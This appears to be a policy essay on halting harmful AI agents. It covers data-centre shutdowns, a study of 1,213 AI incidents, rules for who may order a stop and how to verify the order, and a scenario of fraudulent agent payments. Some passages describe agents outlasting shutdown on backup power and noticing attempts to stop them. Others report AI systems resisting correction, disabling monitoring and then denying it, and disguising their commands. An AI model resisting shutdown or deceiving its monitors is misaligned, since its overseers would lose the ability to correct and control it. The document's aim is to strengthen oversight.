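Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes a power line failure in Virginia in July 2024 that involved about 1,500 megawatts. The line short-circuited several times in quick succession, and nearby data centres switched to backup power. Many backup systems count disturbances and, after a few within a minute, keep the data centre on backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. In the summer of 2025, a substation fire in Virginia's Loudoun County, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, left some of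 them on backup power for several days.

When electricity is short, a data centre that switches to its own generators helps the grid operator nearly as much as one that shuts down, because either way it stops drawing power from the grid. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to let ERCOT and other grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT a similar power over some large users. If a data centre responds by running its generators, the grid gets the relief it needs without stopping any of the AI agents inside.

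How long a data centre can run without grid power depends mainly on its fuel. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so the 60-megawatt building would need about 100,000 gallons a day, or a dozen tanker trucks. If it stored enough for 48 hours and the utility disconnected it on Monday morning, the agent would still be running on Tuesday night. The owner could make the fuel last much longer by cutting power to other tenants, and fuel deliveries could keep the building running indefinitely. An agent with access to the building's monitoring system would also see the switch to generators, which would warn it that somebody was trying to stop it.

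An effective order would have to cover the data centre's batteries and generators as well as its grid connection. The utility does not control this backup power, so somebody would have to go into the building or persuade the staff there to act. But a person who can get into the building and knows which racks the agent is using can switch off those racks. The utility's switch would be useful mainly against an owner who refused to let anyone in, and then only if officials could also stop fuel deliveries to the generators.

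## A study of 1,213 AI incidents and proposals for dividing the power to stop

Disconnecting a data centre would be an extreme measure. To find out what happens in more ordinary cases, Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents in which an AI system had caused or nearly caused harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. They range from fake videos and biased risk scores to fatal car crashes. Perez used a copy from May 2026, so his data include neither the withdrawal of Fable 5 nor the break-in at Hugging Face. The copy held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm.

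### How two language models sorted the incidents

Perez had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents separately. For each incident, each model judged whether AI was central to the harm, whether stopping the system would have been possible, and what, if anything, had stopped it.

The models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was possible in 60%. These figures overstate the agreement, because two people who each answered "no stop" at random 80% of the time would agree on about two-thirds of the incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and only 0.32 for whether a stop was possible.

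Perez judged some of the disputed incidents himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered in advance. When those rules did not decide a case, he resolved it against his own argument, for example by counting a stop if either model had found one. Resolving such cases the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop to about 86%. The share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models had classified identically. The models could still make the same mistake. He rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the classification of five.

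A stop is also hard to define. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. One shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, and the incident is therefore coded as "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. Both decisions could prevent only later harm, so it is unclear why they are coded differently.

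The larger problem is that the database probably misses many cases in which someone stopped the system early. If a clerk notices an agent's first strange payment and blocks it, probably nobody will report it. If people had quietly stopped another 2,000 harmful systems, counting them would lower the share with no stop from 80% to 30%. The database does include some near misses, but it doesn't label them consistently, so nobody knows how many there are. The 80% figure covers publicly reported harm and doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

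### The fifth that somebody stopped

Of the 241 systems that stopped, companies withdrew 76 voluntarily, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, probably what most people imagine as a "kill switch", stopped the remaining 32. A person or institution had to decide in the other 87% of cases.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 is among the most useful of these cases because it also covers the restart. Flight-control software had contributed to two crashes, and the US aviation regulator grounded every aircraft of the type within days of the second, before anyone had established the cause. China had acted two days earlier. The American order set no date for the planes to return. They first needed a software change, new pilot training and a regulatory review, a process that took until November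 2020. Perez notes that the return depended on evidence that the danger was gone, not on finishing the accident investigation.

More autonomous systems were stopped more often: 18% of the time for simple tools, 23% for systems that assist a human decision, and 32% for agents. This is possibly because many of the agents were vehicles, which regulators already license and watch. Perez does not claim to know the cause, and he warns that the models classified autonomy less reliably than they classified what had stopped a system.

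### Was it the authority or the means that was missing?

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. He classified what was missing in the other 632 as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126.

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is his main example of a legal gap. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of a technical gap. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and no system existed to recognise the danger and stop the car.

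The finding that most gaps are legal depends heavily on how deepfakes and other fabricated media are classified. The coding rules automatically treated them as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lack a right to have the material removed across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would reduce the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez tests a milder change, which affects only the cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and gets 68%. The rule is defensible, but according to the same coding instructions, nobody can reliably screen such material in advance, so both the legal right and the technical means seem to be missing.

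For agents the result is reversed, with a technical gap in 30 of 35 cases. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents of the kind that book trucks or order medicines, which is very little evidence on which to base a law.

AI systems resisted being stopped in just two of the 1,213 incidents. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and the chatbot Grok kept raising an unrelated political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. The small number is only slightly reassuring, because half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few agents had broad access to tools, and Perez warns that a more capable system may attempt only what it expects to get away with.

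### A working stop at every site

Perez proposes that whoever controls a point where an agent can be stopped, from the model to the power supply, should be required to keep a working way to stop it there and to use it when ordered. The companies involved would also need an interruption plan that binds all of them before the agent goes into service.

The response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, suggests why the plan should be binding. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Anybody who disliked a request could leave, and one participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

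Perez would also give a public agency emergency power over the infrastructure that agents use, including cloud companies and model-hosting services. The agency could act when serious harm was imminent, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would make an official wait for an incident. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and state the conditions for resuming it. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. This would make it harder to renew orders out of habit, as the Energy Department seems to have done with the Campbell coal plant.

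Requiring a specific target might also help an order survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the government had to issue a second ban. An order against "all AI agents" would invite the same objection. The proposal is less specific about who would give the order. It refers to the agency that oversees the system, but no US agency has that job.

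To decide well, the agency would need evidence from sources other than the developer. A hospital may notice an agent's mistakes before the developer does, but it can't inspect the model the way an airline's engineers can inspect an aircraft. Perez would therefore give deployers access to the developer's testing records. Under EU rules, a deployer must report a serious incident to the supplier first, but he would have the regulator learn of it at the same time. If a deployer had credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Perez would also give outside evaluators a legal right to inspect models. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but these promises are voluntary and the companies could withdraw them.

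The rest of the proposal assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual switch that anybody present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would need to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Some actions, such as deleting files or transferring money, would take effect only after a delay, and essential records would be kept where the agent could not reach them.

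The 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows how a stop can fail after it seems to have worked. A train carrying oil was parked on a slope, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running engine. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Anyone who halts an agent similarly needs to know what the agent was keeping under control, such as the temperature of stored medicine.

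### Who may recommend a stop and who may order one

US federal law protects refinery workers who refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but it does not let them shut down the unit. California's refinery rule, in force since 2017, lets any employee recommend a shutdown, which the operator in charge may then order. The rule is part of a safety regulation that the California Department of Industrial Relations (2026) has proposed amending in response to an oil industry lawsuit.

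The division makes sense because the person who smells gas may not know how to shut the unit down safely. A company running AI agents could adopt it fairly easily. Any employee could recommend a halt, and a named person on duty would have to accept or reject it and record why. The OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026 might then have forced somebody to decide. The outcome might have been the same, but OpenAI would have known who made the decision and why.

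Outsiders may also need a way to raise the alarm. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. This limits the damage from misuse; one train company counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. An AI company could similarly let an outsider's report pause a task that is easy to resume, but send the report to a person when a pause could be dangerous.

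Something has to check that an order to stop is genuine, whoever gives it. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent that shut itself down for a stranger had judged who its owner was "primarily from the display name and conversational tone". This was partly a design mistake, because the check should not have been left to the agent. Perez argues that a separate system should verify who is giving an order and whether that person is entitled to give it.

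Such a system could require the duty officer to sign each order with a digital key. It would then look up what that officer may stop, and reject any order more than a few minutes old so that nobody could copy an order and reuse it later. For orders by phone, the recipient could call back on a number agreed in advance. The grid's repeat-back rule would not be enough, because an impostor who gave a false order could also confirm it.

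Strict checks can also delay a genuine stop. Victorian railways avoided this delay. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, guards, gatekeepers and other staff near an obstruction could clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, whoever had put it there, and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, he had to assume danger ahead.

An AI agent's control system could treat an unverified order in much the same way, pausing the agent for ten minutes while somebody checked. Longer halts, file deletions and privilege transfers would require proof of identity. Under these rules, Shapira's stranger would have gained only a ten-minute pause. Attackers might send false orders repeatedly, so the system would need to limit how many unverified pauses it accepted.

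### Who would write the rules?

Several authors want a private body to set standards for AI under government supervision. Christopher Covino, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, proposed NERC as the model. Congress was then discussing rules for the hospitals and banks that use AI, and Covino wanted developers to have duties as well. He thought Congress might accept industry-written standards more readily than a new regulator, but he expected objections that the industry would write lax rules and police itself.

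In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) prefers a model from financial regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By July 2026, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had all supported something similar for AI.

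Under Thomas's proposal, every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join the body. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board. A fee on computing providers would pay for the staff, who would audit developers' training and monitoring. A government supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would approve the rules. If the body missed the deadline for a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write the rule itself.

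FERC has no such backstop, and experience with NERC suggests that the lack of one matters. Macey, Welton and Wiseman, in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, find that after cold weather in the South, FERC repeatedly recommended making winter preparations mandatory for power plants. NERC began writing a standard only after the disaster of February 2021. They also criticise NERC for publishing assessments based on data from regional bodies that utilities often control or strongly influence. NERC has people review the data, but the utilities can profit from the conclusions. An AI body that relied on developers' own test results would have the same weakness. The audits in Thomas's design would help if the auditors could run their own tests.

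The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that a single self-regulatory body would not stay private for long. It would write the tests, investigate companies, judge disputes and punish violations, and it could keep a developer's products off the market by expelling the developer. Courts require public officials to supervise a private body with that much power, and close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Congress expanded the SEC's control over the securities industry's private regulators in 1975 for similar reasons. More recently, an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

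That ruling suggests that a private AI body might have to wait for an agency before ordering a developer to halt a model, at least if the halt threatened to put the developer out of business. The Cato Institute would avoid the problem by leaving such decisions to agencies. It proposes several specialised private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity supervised by CISA and one for biological risks supervised by the health department, with CAISI setting minimum standards for all of them. Specialists might well write better tests, but in an emergency a company would have to work out whom to call, and an agent that hacks a laboratory could concern both the cybersecurity and the biological bodies.

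None of these proposals would create anything like a reliability coordinator. NERC writes the rules on who may order a utility to cut 240 megawatts and who must obey, but it does not give the order itself. An AI standards body could write similar rules, but someone would still have to be on duty around the clock, able to see what was happening at several companies and entitled to give them instructions. Thomas's supervisor could suspend a model after a major violation, but its process of audits, settlements and appeals would be far too slow for an agent already doing damage.

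### Where the comparison with a grid is weakest

Grid operators can all read the same frequency, and AI has no equivalent. This is a disadvantage, but frequency is less useful than it looks, and it was a poor guide to the trouble in both Ohio and Spain. Operators also rely on many local measurements, and companies could similarly measure how many accounts agents open, how many machines they rent and how much money they move. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

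Counts kept by each company can miss a problem spread over many companies. If an agent opens five accounts at each of 100 companies and every company's limit is ten, no alarm goes off. Somebody would have to add the figures together, as a reliability coordinator does for a wide area of the power grid. The companies might be reluctant to share their figures, and a total of 500 accounts would mean little unless they could also tell that the same agent had opened them.

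A harder problem is that an AI agent, unlike an electrical transformer, may try to deceive its operator. In experiments, AI models have disabled their monitoring and then denied it, and some of OpenAI's agents disguised the commands they were running. The best response is to measure an agent's effects through systems it does not control. An agent may be able to falsify its own log, but to falsify a bank's record of a payment it would also have to break into the bank's systems. Chips or credentials that stop working unless somebody renews them would also help, because the agent would have to obtain a renewal rather than just block a stop command.

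Other industries already protect their shutdown systems from attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. Existing protections are some reason to think that engineers can design shutdown systems to resist an attacker, but the Saudi case is a warning that an attacker may be able to reach even a separate safety system. An agent that had broken into both the bank and the monitoring company could defeat most of the measures described here.

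Grid authorities also know who the operators are, because companies must register. No complete register exists of people who run AI agents. The EU will have a public database of certain high-risk systems, and New York will publish a list of large developers, but an official could not use either to find out which company was running an agent that had just attacked a hospital. The grid's register has had gaps too. According to Macey and colleagues, FERC issued an order in November 2022 about registering resources such as solar and wind plants that connect through power electronics.

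A register could start with the much smaller number of companies that host models or rent out large amounts of computing power, and list a contact at each who answers at any hour. Those companies could then trace the customer. This would cover most agents that depend on the largest models, since few people can run those at home. It would not cover a smaller model running on somebody's own machine, or one hosted in a country that did not take part.

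### Wrongful payments on a Friday evening

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay suppliers for 30 client companies. A developer runs the model, a cloud provider hosts the rest of the program, and all the clients use the same bank. At 18:00 on a Friday, a fraudster slips false account numbers into the supplier list, and the agent starts paying them. It makes four payments a minute, averaging $5,000 each, so the clients lose $20,000 a minute.

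The first stop should be at the bank, because it is closest to the harm. If the model were halted first, the bank would still process the payments it had already received. The companies could agree on a plan like this beforehand.

| Time | Who may act | What they may do | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | The bank's automatic limit | Hold payments to recently changed account numbers | A threshold agreed in advance |
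| First minute | A clerk at any client | Pause that client's payments | Her normal login |
| First hour | The accounting firm's duty officer | Revoke the agent's credentials for all 30 clients | A signed order |
| First hour | The cloud provider and the developer | Freeze the program's machines and cut off the firm's access to the model | A verified call from the duty officer |
| First day | A public agency | Order a company that has refused or cannot be reached to stop a specified activity | Written reasons and an expiry date |

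A bank limit of three payments a minute to changed account numbers would take effect within the first minute, after $15,000 had been paid out. It would sometimes catch honest changes too, such as when several suppliers move to a new bank, so the bank should hold only the suspicious payments and let wages go through.

Suppose the limit fails and a clerk notices the problem at 18:40. By then the agent has made 160 payments, worth $800,000. If the bank holds every payment by an agent for an hour before making it final, it can cancel all 160. If it holds them for only 15 minutes, it can cancel only the last 60 and loses $500,000. A longer delay protects more money but annoys suppliers waiting to be paid, so the bank might apply it only to new or changed accounts.

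For the first hour, the plan should put the accounting firm's duty officer in charge, because only her firm knows what the agent was supposed to do for all 30 clients. She can tell the cloud provider to preserve the machines before anyone switches them off. The bank should not have to wait for her, and if she doesn't answer within ten minutes, its duty officer should take over. The plan should also protect the bank from claims over a hold that followed the agreed threshold. Otherwise the bank might pay for a false alarm, while its customers would bear most of the cost of a fraud. A similar imbalance distorts decisions about wildfire shutoffs.

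The plan covers only the companies that signed it. If the agent has also opened an account at a second bank and sent money there, the first bank can ask for a freeze but can't require one. The second bank may reasonably wonder whether the caller is the fraudster. A public agency would be most useful here, because it could verify the request and turn it into an order. It could also warn other firms that use the same supplier list, whose agents might be making the same payments. No AI law in the United States provides for such an order, so the first bank would have to rely on cooperation, banking rules or a court.

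By Saturday morning the payments have stopped, and the clients want their agent back. The duty officer should first compare the supplier list with a copy that neither the agent nor the fraudster could have changed, and check whether the agent opened any accounts or scheduled any later payments. The bank can release the genuine payments during these checks. For the first few days after the agent restarts, a person could approve each payment to a changed account number and have the authority to halt the agent again without calling anyone.
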